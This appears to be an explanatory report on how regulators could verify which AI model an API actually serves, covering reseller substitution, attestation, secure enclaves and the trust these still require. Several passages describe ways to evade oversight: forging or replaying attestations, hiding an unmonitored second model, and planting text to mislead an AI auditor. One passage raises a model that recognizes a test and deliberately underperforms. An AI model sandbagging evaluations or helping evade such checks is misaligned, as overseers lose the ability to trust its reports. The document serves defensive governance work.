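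Passing the check also doesn't mean that the product is sound. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers, even though it scored poorly on medical questions there. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers used the real model but cut back its "thinking", the reasoning it does before it answers. At one reseller, Gemini-2.5-pro lost 40 percentage points on the mathematics competition, but the equality test found no difference when run on the same competition's questions.

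These differences can distort safety research too. Zhang and colleagues sent Gemini-2.5-flash harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. With one type of disguise, the official service's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' about 0.67. A researcher relying on a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it is. Buyers may be unable to complain to the seller, since 15 of the 17 resellers did not say clearly who ran them and four have since shut down.

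### When the developer is mistaken

A developer can also be wrong about its own service, as the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 show. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notices about them. One fault affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became more common from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, according to a company report cited by Chauvin and colleagues. If a regulator had asked in mid-August whether customers were getting Sonnet 4 as Anthropic intended, the company would probably have said yes in good faith.

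It isn't clear that an outside test would have done better. Anthropic's API did not return token probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, and the equality test was already failing at a share higher than 16%. But some of the faults put odd characters into the text, a much cruder change than light quantization. A daily test might have caught this before enough users complained.

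Executives may also not know what their own staff have done. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. Chauvin and colleagues report that the company blamed rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

### Closed models have no outside reference copy

All of these tests need reference answers to compare the model's answers with. For a closed model bought through a reseller, these can come from the developer's official service, as they did for Zhang and colleagues, but then the tester has to trust that service.

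If M's developer is the party in doubt, no outsider has a trusted copy of M to compare the API's answers with. A regulator can still save the API's answers in January and test in June whether new answers come from the same source. A difference would show that something had changed, but a match would show only that the test had detected no change since January. The model that answered in January might also not have been M.

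Auditors could improve on this if the developer let them examine M on site. They could record its answers to a secret set of prompts and later compare them with the answers the public gets. A match would be evidence that the public model was the one they had examined. They would still need a way to verify which weights the on-site machine was running, and the comparison could miss light quantization or a different model answering a small share of requests.

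A test that finds a change doesn't identify the cause. New weights, an edited system prompt and an update to the GPU software can all shift the probabilities. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in 2025 was probably a revision to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. The displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer for an explanation and supporting records whenever a test finds a change.

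### What counts as the same model

An API provider can serve a different model under the same name. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. The tied-prompt method detected the switch. Together AI had disclosed it in a public log of changes, but a customer who never read the log could have kept citing the old name.

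A product can also get worse while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in 2026 to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the tool discard Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from the prompt change.

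Anthropic had tested that instruction for weeks without seeing a problem, and its own evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. It says none of this affected the API, so a perfect identity test on the API would have passed throughout, while people using the same models through Claude Code got worse results.

An identity claim about M therefore has to specify most of the settings needed to make a test score repeatable, and how much reasoning M may do. If the service sends some requests to a smaller model, the claim must also include the rule for choosing them. Some of these details matter much more than others. On M's hacking test, rounding the weights to 8 bits might hardly change the score, while cutting the reasoning short could make a capable model look harmless.

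The regulator would have to decide which settings may vary, and by how much, before it could test whether the public is getting the model it approved. A strict definition of M would make every software update a new model, while a loose one would let the developer test a cautious version and sell a different one under the same name.

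## Experiments with attestation and secure enclaves

If M runs inside a secure enclave, an outsider can check which weights produced an answer without owning a copy of M or trusting the host. The outsider relies on an attestation, which is a signed report from the chip on the software it has loaded. Since 2025, several groups have built prototypes that use attestations to support test scores. On the newest GPUs, the protection no longer slows a model down much.

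### Attestation step by step

The process begins when the machine starts. The chip hashes the first piece of software before running it, that software hashes the next piece, and so on through the firmware, the operating system and the application. Engineers call these hashes measurements. They go into a protected register that software can add to but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, next component)

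If the host loads a modified operating system, the register ends up with a different value, and nothing that loads later can restore the right one.

A verifier, such as M's regulator, then sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the resulting attestation σ as

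σ = Sign(hash(code), nonce)

where only the hardware can use the signing key. Without the nonce, the host could save a good report in January and present it again in June, after changing the software.

Many of the prototypes use Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). TDX signs its reports in two stages, as *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains. The processor first writes a report and seals it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A special Intel enclave then checks the seal and signs the report with a key that outsiders can verify. The host carries the report from the processor to the enclave, but can't change it without breaking the seal.

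The regulator follows a chain of certificates from the signature up to the chip vendor, which shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It confirms that the nonce is its own and that the firmware has no known security holes. Finally, it compares the measurements with the values it expects. To get those values, someone has to read the source code, build the program and hash the result. This works only if every build produces an identical file, which Gloria Z says is not yet the norm. Many projects rely on a trusted build service instead.

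Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurements are perhaps the most likely way for this to fail. If a configuration setting can switch off M's safety filter and the measurements don't cover that setting, the host could switch off the filter and still produce a valid attestation.

Model weights usually arrive after the machine has started, so the measured program has to hash them itself. If it hashes the file on disk and loads it later, the host can swap the file in between. Duddu and He avoid this by hashing the copy already in protected memory.

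### Joining a CPU enclave to a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, whose memory lies outside the CPU's enclave. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs therefore have a confidential mode with its own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in detail. Software in the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report with measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with a key that it created at startup and certified with an identity key built into the chip. The software traces the certificates back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

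The CPU and GPU also agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them, so a host that taps the connection can't read the data. In PAL\*M, the virtual machine includes the GPU's report in its own, so the regulator gets evidence about both chips at once. If the host attached an ordinary GPU, the GPU's report would be missing.

M's developer should hand over the key to M's weights only after both reports pass. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* follows this rule, so the weights become readable only inside the measured software. Which program receives the key also matters. Schambach and colleagues point out that many cloud services run on Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of servers, and that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read its data, even when the hardware is working correctly. Their system gives keys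 only to the attested application and disables the tools for copying its memory.

### An attested test of M

*Attestable Audits* applies this to model evaluations. Suppose M's hacking test has 50 tasks. The auditor wants to keep the tasks secret so the developer can't train M on them, and the developer wants to keep M's weights secret. The test could run as follows.

1. The developer and the auditor approve the program that will run in the enclave, and each works out what its measurements should be.
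2. The enclave starts, creates a new pair of encryption keys, and includes the public one in its attestation. Both sides check the attestation. The private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The developer encrypts M's weights with the public key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the tasks and the code that marks the answers.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither the model nor the marking code can tamper with the rest of the program.
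5. The enclave releases only the score, in an attestation that also contains the hashes of the weights and the test. A public log stores the attestation.

Even if the marking code were written to leak M's weights, as the developer might fear, a score could carry less than six bits of information, because a score from 0 to 50 has only 51 possible values. M's weights run to trillions of bits.

If the hardware works as designed and the approved program has no serious bugs, the developer can neither swap M for another model nor alter the score. The attestation proves which weights and which test produced the score, identifying each by its hash. The host can still switch off the machine or block the result, so the auditor should treat a missing score as a failure. The developer also can't secretly run the test 20 times and submit the lowest score. Each new enclave has a new key, so the auditor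 has to encrypt the tasks again for every run and therefore knows how many runs there were.

A valid attestation doesn't show that the test was any good. The enclave will sign a low score even if the test was badly designed, or if M recognized it and deliberately underperformed. M could still recognize the test if the tasks were kept secret from the developer, because M has to read them and their style may reveal that they are a test.

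Releasing only a score makes such problems harder to notice, because the auditor can't read M's answers to see whether it gave up or a tool broke. A sensible compromise might be to release a few transcripts after the developer has checked them for trade secrets, though the auditor should choose which ones. The tools would also have to run in an attested environment, or the host could send M false error messages. The prototypes have mostly run simpler tests, such as multiple-choice questions, summaries and translations.

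The score also doesn't show that M is the developer's only model. Gloria Z explains that a host can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and run a different model there without monitoring. The two machines are isolated, so the first one's attestation remains valid and contains no trace of the second.

### From the tested model to the served one

The hash in the attestation also lets users check that they are getting the model that was tested. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave that serves customers downloads the test's attestation from the public log, hashes the weights as they load, and stops if the result differs from the hash in the attestation. A user's software checks the serving enclave's own attestation before sending a prompt. Each answer comes with a signed receipt that links the model, its test score, the prompt and the answer. If M helped someone break into a computer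 system, the user could give the receipt to the regulator as evidence that the test had missed something.

Having the hardware sign every receipt would be slow, since producing an attestation took about a second in the PAL\*M experiments. Duddu and He instead have the enclave create its own signing key. The hardware attests the key once, and the enclave then uses it to sign individual answers. They also hash the weights only once, at startup. For a batch of answers to different people, they combine the hashes in a tree and sign only the value at the top. Each person can check their own answer without seeing anyone else's.

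A receipt should cover M's settings as well as its weights. PAL\*M's records include the tokenizer and, for a chat, the whole conversation so far, so the host can't drop earlier messages undetected. Duddu and He add the system prompt. A regulator would also want the sampling settings and the limit on M's reasoning.

Attestation is also useful against some honest mistakes. *Attestable Audits* mentions mixed-up test results and accidentally releasing the wrong version of a model. But attestation would not have caught every fault that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. If the approved serving software has a bug that makes it choose poor tokens, the attestation will still correctly show that the approved software ran.

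The receipts also protect only the people who check them. A host could serve the regulator and a few careful customers from an attested enclave, and serve everyone else a cheaper model from an ordinary server. M's official app could refuse to connect without a valid attestation, but then somebody has to audit the app.

*Attestable Audits* has an optional step for models too large for the enclave. An enclave makes a quantized copy and attests that it came from the original. The auditor then tests the copy. The attestation proves where the copy came from, but not that it is as capable as the original. In the prototype, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the 16-bit version got 58.9%, partly because it could also take in longer texts. Such a gap favors the developer on a test where the developer wants a low score. The regulator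 should insist on testing the version that customers use.

### The prototypes

*Attestable Audits* built a prototype in 2025 with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could use only CPUs. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with a CPU outside an enclave.

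Most of this cost came from using CPUs. Without the enclave, the model produced 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of processor cores, only slightly more than with it. The enclave roughly doubled the price of CPU inference because it required renting a larger machine.

PAL\*M, from January 2026, combines Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both runs in each comparison took place inside the enclave, so the results measure the overhead of the extra hashing and signing but not of the enclave itself.

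| Task with Llama-3.1-8B | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge test, questions in protected memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min |
| General-knowledge test, questions read from disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s |
| Proof for a single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |

The single prompt has a high overhead because most of the extra time goes to hashing the 15 gigabytes of weights, which the system has to do however short the conversation is. Hashing the weights once at startup, as Duddu and He do, would remove most of this overhead from later prompts.

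PAL\*M can also attest how a developer trained a model. Training data is often too large for protected memory, so the software reads it from a disk that the host controls, usually in random order. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for each order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record d together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime q:

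H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × h(d₃, 3) × … mod q

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so an honest run always gives the same H. If the host alters, repeats or replaces records, H changes. Hashing each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds. This took up over 60% of the processing time in simple data cleaning, but the total slowdown for fine-tuning stayed below 3%. The developer could use a record of such a run to show that a customer's version of M came from the tested weights and a particular set of additional data. The regulator would still have to decide whether the new version needed its own test.

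Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The security properties held under their assumptions. The model treats the CPU and GPU as one trusted unit, and the analysis leaves out physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through things like timing or memory use.

Each of these projects designed its own protocol, and a new kind of audit would normally need another. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers reusable components that users can combine into longer procedures involving several parties. For example, one enclave might test M and pass its signed result to a second that serves M to customers. The paper describes three uses: serving a model with an attested capability score, running a confidential benchmark, and letting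 two parties verify capabilities to each other. Its open-source version runs on Intel TDX, and the team demonstrated the confidential benchmark from start to finish. Standard components would help regulators, who could review them once instead of examining a new protocol for every audit.

### Speed and size on current GPUs

Reports of how much confidential mode slows a GPU vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured 15% fewer tokens per second on a single H100 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% fewer for one with 30 billion. They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed. On the later H200, Schambach and colleagues found that the time between tokens grew by 74% when the server handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64 at once.

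In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain much of this variation. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, using a server with eight B200 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Workload on B200 chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | usually about 1% or less |
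| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, long replies | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, long replies | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, short replies | 14% |

The GPU does arithmetic as fast as before, but sending data or commands across an encrypted connection causes delays. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, and ordinary software may send nearly 200 commands for each step of generating text, which adds about two milliseconds per step. Asad and Grunseid removed most of this delay by bundling the commands and copying finished tokens in the background. Standard software did not yet copy tokens this way, so a regulator who uses it today could easily see the longer delays.

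Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Most of that slowdown occurs while the model reads the prompt, so it matters less when the reply is long. A test with long questions and one-word answers would probably slow down by more than 10%, while M's hacking test, in which M works through many steps, should slow down by closer to 3%. Training on eight GPUs took 10% to 13% longer in the recommended number format.

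Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not test whether the protection is secure or how long attestation takes. But they ran the same machine with confidential mode on and off, which is a better comparison than most, and they reported bad results as well as good ones. Even a 39% slowdown requires only about 1.6 times as much GPU time per token, far less than FlashProve's cryptographic proofs need.

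Whether a frontier model fits in a secure enclave depends on its size, which leading developers seldom publish. In 2025 *Attestable Audits* described GPU enclaves as limited to a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid have since run a model with 397 billion parameters across eight GPUs, losing about 11% of its speed with prompts of 4,000 tokens and 2% with prompts of 32,000. Those eight GPUs have roughly 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes and leave roughly 460 for working memory. So an auditor could probably test many frontier models on one server today.

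Serving such a model to millions of people is harder, because large services often divide the work among several servers. Confidential mode on these chips blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPUs. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia says that its protection covers the whole rack. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale system to do this. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has entered production and lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. To check a model running on such a rack, the regulator would need evidence about dozens of chips and the switches between them. The program of the CC Summit (2026) lists a talk on Nvidia's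 attestation technology that describes it as a challenge to treat them all as one trusted system.

### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Some questions about M's developer call for judgment instead of a test score. For example, a regulator might ask whether the company's internal records mention a dangerous result missing from its report. The developer won't want to hand over the records, and the regulator may not want to reveal exactly what it is looking for. A language model in an enclave could read the records and release only its answer to the regulator's question. If the model's weights are public, both sides can examine it beforehand, and attestation shows that nobody has replaced it.

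Duddu and He built a working version, and note that Shumailov and colleagues had proposed something similar. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a TDX machine with one H100. In one example, two parties hold secret lists of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which kinds of fraud appear on both. An enclave is far more practical than purely cryptographic methods of running a language model on secret data, because those can take hundreds of seconds per token.

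The enclave keeps the host from reading the secrets, but the model can still reveal them in its answers if someone asks cleverly enough. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. Because the time a model takes reveals how long its answer is, they made every answer take equally long. They report that hardly any secrets leaked and that the models' scores on general tests fell by less than six percentage points. The result for paraphrased secrets is weaker than it looks, since the judge that searched for leaks was also Qwen3-8B and may have missed the same leaks as the checker.

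An adversarial developer could mislead this kind of auditor in other ways. It could leave out damaging records, because the enclave would attest only to the files it received. It could also download the open model and test sentences on it until it found one that made the model answer "no" when planted in the records. Approving several models and choosing one at random at the last moment would make this harder. Limiting the answer to "yes" or "no" reduces how much information can leak, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

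The attestation proves that a particular model read particular files and gave this answer. The answer's reliability depends on the model's judgment, and an 8-billion-parameter model could easily misunderstand a long technical record. The Blackwell measurements suggest that a much larger open model could now do the same job with only a small loss of speed.

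## Enclaves in commercial use and the trust they still need

Several companies already run AI models in enclaves for the public. They built these services to handle personal data, such as private messages, without being able to read it. M's regulator has a different concern but could use much of the same technology, because a promise of privacy is believable only if outsiders can check what software a server is running.

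### The services and what outsiders can check

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service the company introduced in 2024 for requests too complex for an iPhone's own models. The servers use Apple's own chips. A phone sends a request only if the measurements in the server's attestation match a release in a public log. Apple promised to publish the full software of every release in binary form (the instructions that the machine runs) within 90 days of listing it there. It also promised tools for studying the software and rewards for finding flaws. It publishes source code only for some security-critical parts.

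In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that combine Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Nvidia says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. Apple still controls the software and has promised to publish all the binaries for these servers too, but it planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

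Google launched a similar service for its Gemini models in November 2025, but outsiders could check much less of it. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes hashes of the server programs before it uses them. A hash shows whether a program has changed but not what it does, and at launch Google let only outside auditors inspect the programs and their source code. The user's device checks the first server it reaches. Google's own systems check the machines behind that server, including those running the model, against reference values that Google keeps internal. The company said that later releases would let outside experts inspect this evidence.

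Meta's WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarize unread messages and suggest wording. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide that Meta updated in October 2026, describes servers with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. The app compares each server's measurements with a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the service, wrote that fully verifiable transparency would require all the files to be open source and covered by attestation.

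Businesses can buy this kind of protection too. On September 16, 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added it to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director saying that every answer comes with an attestation. Kerner found it unclear, however, whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. Intel holds the expected measurements and confirms that a machine matches them. Cohere plans to publish the source code of all its serving software, which would go further than Apple's partial release.

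Kerner connects the launch with public disputes over which customer data OpenAI and Anthropic had seen and kept. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after it changed its retention policy. Anthropic has published design material on enclaves, which Gloria Z drew on in June 2026. However, the services Gloria Z described as already in production were from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the company Tinfoil.

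An enclave protects only what happens inside it. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a user runs a personal agent in an Amazon enclave, but the enclave no longer protects the agent's prompts once they are sent to Claude through Anthropic's API.

### Which model is running

A service can keep its users' messages secret whichever model it runs, so these companies had little need to prove the model's identity. WhatsApp comes closest to proving it, because its log covers model weights as well as programs. Each request from an Apple phone specifies a model, and Apple's servers protect model files against alteration in the same way as code, but the log that Apple promised lists measurements of code. Google's published hashes are of programs.

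If M's developer adopted WhatsApp's design and listed a hash of M's weights, a user's device could confirm that the server had loaded a listed model. The regulator would still have to establish that this hash belongs to the model the auditors tested, perhaps with an attested test.

Old entries also have to expire. If January's weights stay on the list, the host can still serve them in June, after the regulator has asked for a safer version. Trail of Bits, another security firm that examined WhatsApp's service, found that entries in the service's log did not expire. Meta's current guide describes ways to expire and revoke them.

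Apple, Google and Meta all send requests through an outside company that hides the user's internet address, and they use anonymous credentials, so the host can't steer a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. The same arrangement would make it hard for M's host to recognize the regulator's account and answer its requests with a tamer model.

Other privacy features would hinder an overseer. Apple's servers delete each request once they have answered it, and WhatsApp's retain no access to messages after a session ends. A regulator who wanted to re-run a sample of M's old answers would find no records. Gloria Z suggests having the attested software apply safety filters and add a summary of its work to a tamper-evident log, without exposing what people typed. Enclave services can also keep data under protection, as Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side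 memory* (2026) announced for Google's service in September.

### From source code to the measured program

A measurement is only a hash. If it matches the expected value, the regulator knows that M's server is running a particular binary. But reviewers mostly read source code, and a developer could show them clean source code while running a binary built from different code.

A reproducible build prevents this. Two builds of the same source code often differ slightly, for example because the compiler records the time or a library has been updated. The developer can prevent these differences by fixing the exact version of every tool, library and script, and removing anything that varies between machines. Anyone who repeats the build then gets an identical file. M's regulator could ask two unconnected firms to build the approved source code. If both firms' files matched the hash in the attestation,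 the regulator would no longer have to trust the developer's build machines. It would still have to trust the compiler, since both firms might use one with a backdoor like Thompson's.

The large clouds don't yet let customers confirm that the software beneath their programs was built from published source code, according to a comparison by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Google Cloud publishes signed binaries of its startup firmware but not the source code. Microsoft has published the source code of the layer that Azure measures, but customers can't confirm that the running copy came from it. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds at WhatsApp a high-severity problem.

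Even with a reproducible build, the developer could prepare a special version for one customer. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of releases that its keeper can add to but can't change without detection. The keeper hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value covers the whole list. To prove that a list of a million releases includes a particular one, the keeper supplies about 20 hashes, which the user's device uses to recompute that value. A similar proof shows that today's list still contains everything in yesterday's.

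If M's developer wanted to give one customer a version of M without its safety filter, it would have to list that version, and a researcher might notice it. Otherwise, the customer's app would refuse to connect. The list's keeper could cheat by showing that customer a different list from everyone else's. Several independent observers can catch this by comparing the values they receive. Trail of Bits noted that WhatsApp's log depended on one central party being honest.

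A log also doesn't stop a bad release from running. Under Apple's 90-day rule, a harmful version could serve users for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

### What reviewers found at WhatsApp

The regulator also depends on whoever reads the code. WhatsApp provides some of the best public evidence of what such readers find, because two firms examined the same service. NCC Group reported 21 findings. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues that the firm found before launch, eight of them high-severity.

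Several of the serious issues allowed a compromised service to produce a valid attestation. The servers loaded some settings after taking the measurements, so a malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to run unapproved code. The attestation contained no fresh random number, so someone who broke into one enclave could have impersonated the service indefinitely. The software that ran the language models also did not verify the GPUs' attestations.

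Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before the launch. The remaining eight were minor, and Meta explained why it was leaving them unfixed. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the idea of enclaves, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. Nothing suggests that Meta made these mistakes on purpose, but an adversarial developer could have left the same flaws deliberately, and a reviewer would have had trouble recognizing that they were deliberate.

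Reviewers may see less of M than they saw of WhatsApp. Serving software can reveal how a model works, so M's developer might want to keep parts of that software secret. Gloria Z thinks auditors may not need to see the weights, which are only numbers that the program multiplies, but is unsure whether they can judge the software if they see only part of it.

### The chip vendor

Even if the reviewers miss nothing, the attestation can be trusted only if the vendor of the chip that signs it designed the isolation correctly, wrote sound firmware and kept its keys secure.

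Vendors can repair firmware with updates, but then the user's device has to reject machines that haven't installed them. The WhatsApp app at first accepted whatever version number the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer one. Meta now checks the number against a certificate signed by AMD. Vendors don't promise to fix every flaw. According to Meta's guide, AMD excludes certain side channels, so companies that use its chips have to find their own defenses.

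Keys are harder to check. The Ritual engineer suspects, but admits this is speculation, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every processor they sell, and worries that a government could order them to hand the keys over. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. Because these letters are for obtaining records, it isn't clear that one could force a company to hand over a signing key, but other legal orders might. M's own regulator may not mind its government having this power, but a foreign government relying on the same attestation would.

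### Who holds the machine

Researchers reported in 2025 that they had obtained attestation keys from current server chips, using cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations.

Intel and AMD both say this kind of access is outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to resist. AMD plans no firmware update, and the Ritual engineer says new firmware couldn't fix the weakness anyway. The vendors' position makes sense for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly want protection from other software on the machine and from remote administrators, since guards and locked cages deal with intruders.

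These safeguards don't protect against the owner. If M's developer is also the host, the regulator is dealing with a company it doubts that also owns the building, employs the guards and decides who may open a server. That company can open one without breaking in and take as long as it likes. Existing services differ a good deal in this respect.

| Service | Who designs the main chips | Who holds the machines |
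|---|---|---|
| Apple's original service | Apple | Apple |
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | Intel, Nvidia and Google | Google |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google and AMD | Google |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD and Nvidia | Meta |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | A cloud provider |

Apple, in its original service, and Google, in its own, each develop the model, host it and design the chips that run it. An attestation from such a service is useful against a rogue employee or an outside hacker, but if the company itself were dishonest, the signature would be little more reliable than the company's own assurances.

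Trail of Bits found a related weakness at WhatsApp. heise online's *Writing Help* explains that the attestation was not tied to processors that Meta controlled, so an attacker could have used a compromised AMD chip from elsewhere. Meta responded by restricting which processors the app accepts and publishing the identities of its approved machines. These changes protect users from outsiders but not from Meta, which has custody of every machine on the list.

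### Hosting by someone else

The simplest remedy is to put M in an independent company's data center. The developer would then need that company's help, or a spy on its staff, to reach the chips. Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, has argued that no security layer is completely secure and that the technology's real value is making it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose its customers' data. A cloud company that helped to cheat could also lose a huge business if one employee revealed it. This seems a good argument for trusting a cloud company with many customers, but a weaker one for trusting a developer whose own staff would be deceiving only a regulator.

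The regulator also has to know that the chip is in the independent company's building, and an ordinary attestation doesn't include the chip's location. Azure and Amazon add their own signatures to their attestations. When the Ritual engineer compared the clouds, Google didn't add one for its standard protected virtual machines, but did for a more restricted service that runs customers' programs in containers. Amazon's Nitro system, however, doesn't encrypt memory, and the customer has to trust Amazon with the hardware.

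Intel has published a standard way for a host to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, which would let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines too. The tools were not yet available when the engineer wrote, and AMD had announced nothing similar. In the meantime, a project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm which company holds a machine, but checking processors one at a time doesn't scale well.

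Apple keeps its own tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in its service. A similar ledger would be useful to M's regulator if someone other than the developer kept it.

### Guarded and sealed machines

If M has to stay on the developer's premises, the regulator could try to make tampering visible. Apple's original design assumes a skilled attacker with physical access. Staff take high-resolution images of each server's components, then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check it again when it reaches the data center, while an outside observer watches. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of these controls. Requests can't be steered to a chosen machine, so someone who compromised one server would see only a small share of them and couldn't choose whose.

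That last defense doesn't help against a dishonest developer, which could compromise as many of its own servers as it needed. The inspections would help if the regulator ran them. It could install its own seals and cameras and return unannounced to compare the hardware with the original images.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that evidence of tampering is the right standard for AI agreements, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't make it physically impossible to divert nuclear material. Absolute protection against a government is probably unachievable, but a government may hesitate to tamper if it expects to be caught. If M's regulator found a broken seal, it would know to stop relying on the machine's attestations, but it wouldn't know what M had been doing since the last inspection.

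### Using several vendors

On Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A root of trust is the key or circuit from which a chain of attestations starts. With two, stealing a key from one vendor's chip is not enough to fake the whole attestation. The benefit for M's regulator would depend on how independent the vendors were. In Apple's arrangement, Google makes one of the security chips and also holds the machines.

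The regulator could also have several hosts run the same test of M and compare the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance, independently at each of three sites, that someone has compromised the enclave. If the regulator accepts a score only when all three agree, a false score can get through only if all three are compromised, which has a probability of 0.1%. But each site also holds a copy of M's weights, and the chance that at least one copy is exposed is

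1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The Ritual engineer argues more generally that adding operators strengthens the guarantee that the computation was correct but weakens the guarantee that the data stayed secret. Splitting the secret cryptographically among the sites can avoid this problem, but it slows the computation and adds network traffic.

### Opening the chips to inspection

None of these remedies lets the regulator check whether the chip does what its maker says. Gloria Z, who wrote the June 2026 study during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this the biggest problem with using enclaves for AI governance.

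Outsiders can already read open software code, reproduce the build and test the result, and years of attacks by friendly researchers should expose most of the bugs. Gloria Z expects similar work to reduce side channels and physical weaknesses. But buyers can't examine a chip's design, supply chain or manufacture this way, and if an auditor inspected the factory, they would have to trust the auditor. Until they can check the chip themselves, a rival government has no particular reason to accept the vendor's word.

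Gloria Z's answer is open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the small security circuits that start a machine and sign its reports, and some open designs are in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Competing companies already share open encryption methods and the Linux operating system because everyone can inspect them, and they might come to share security chip designs for the same reason. However, publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and the main processor and GPU around an open security circuit would still have closed designs.

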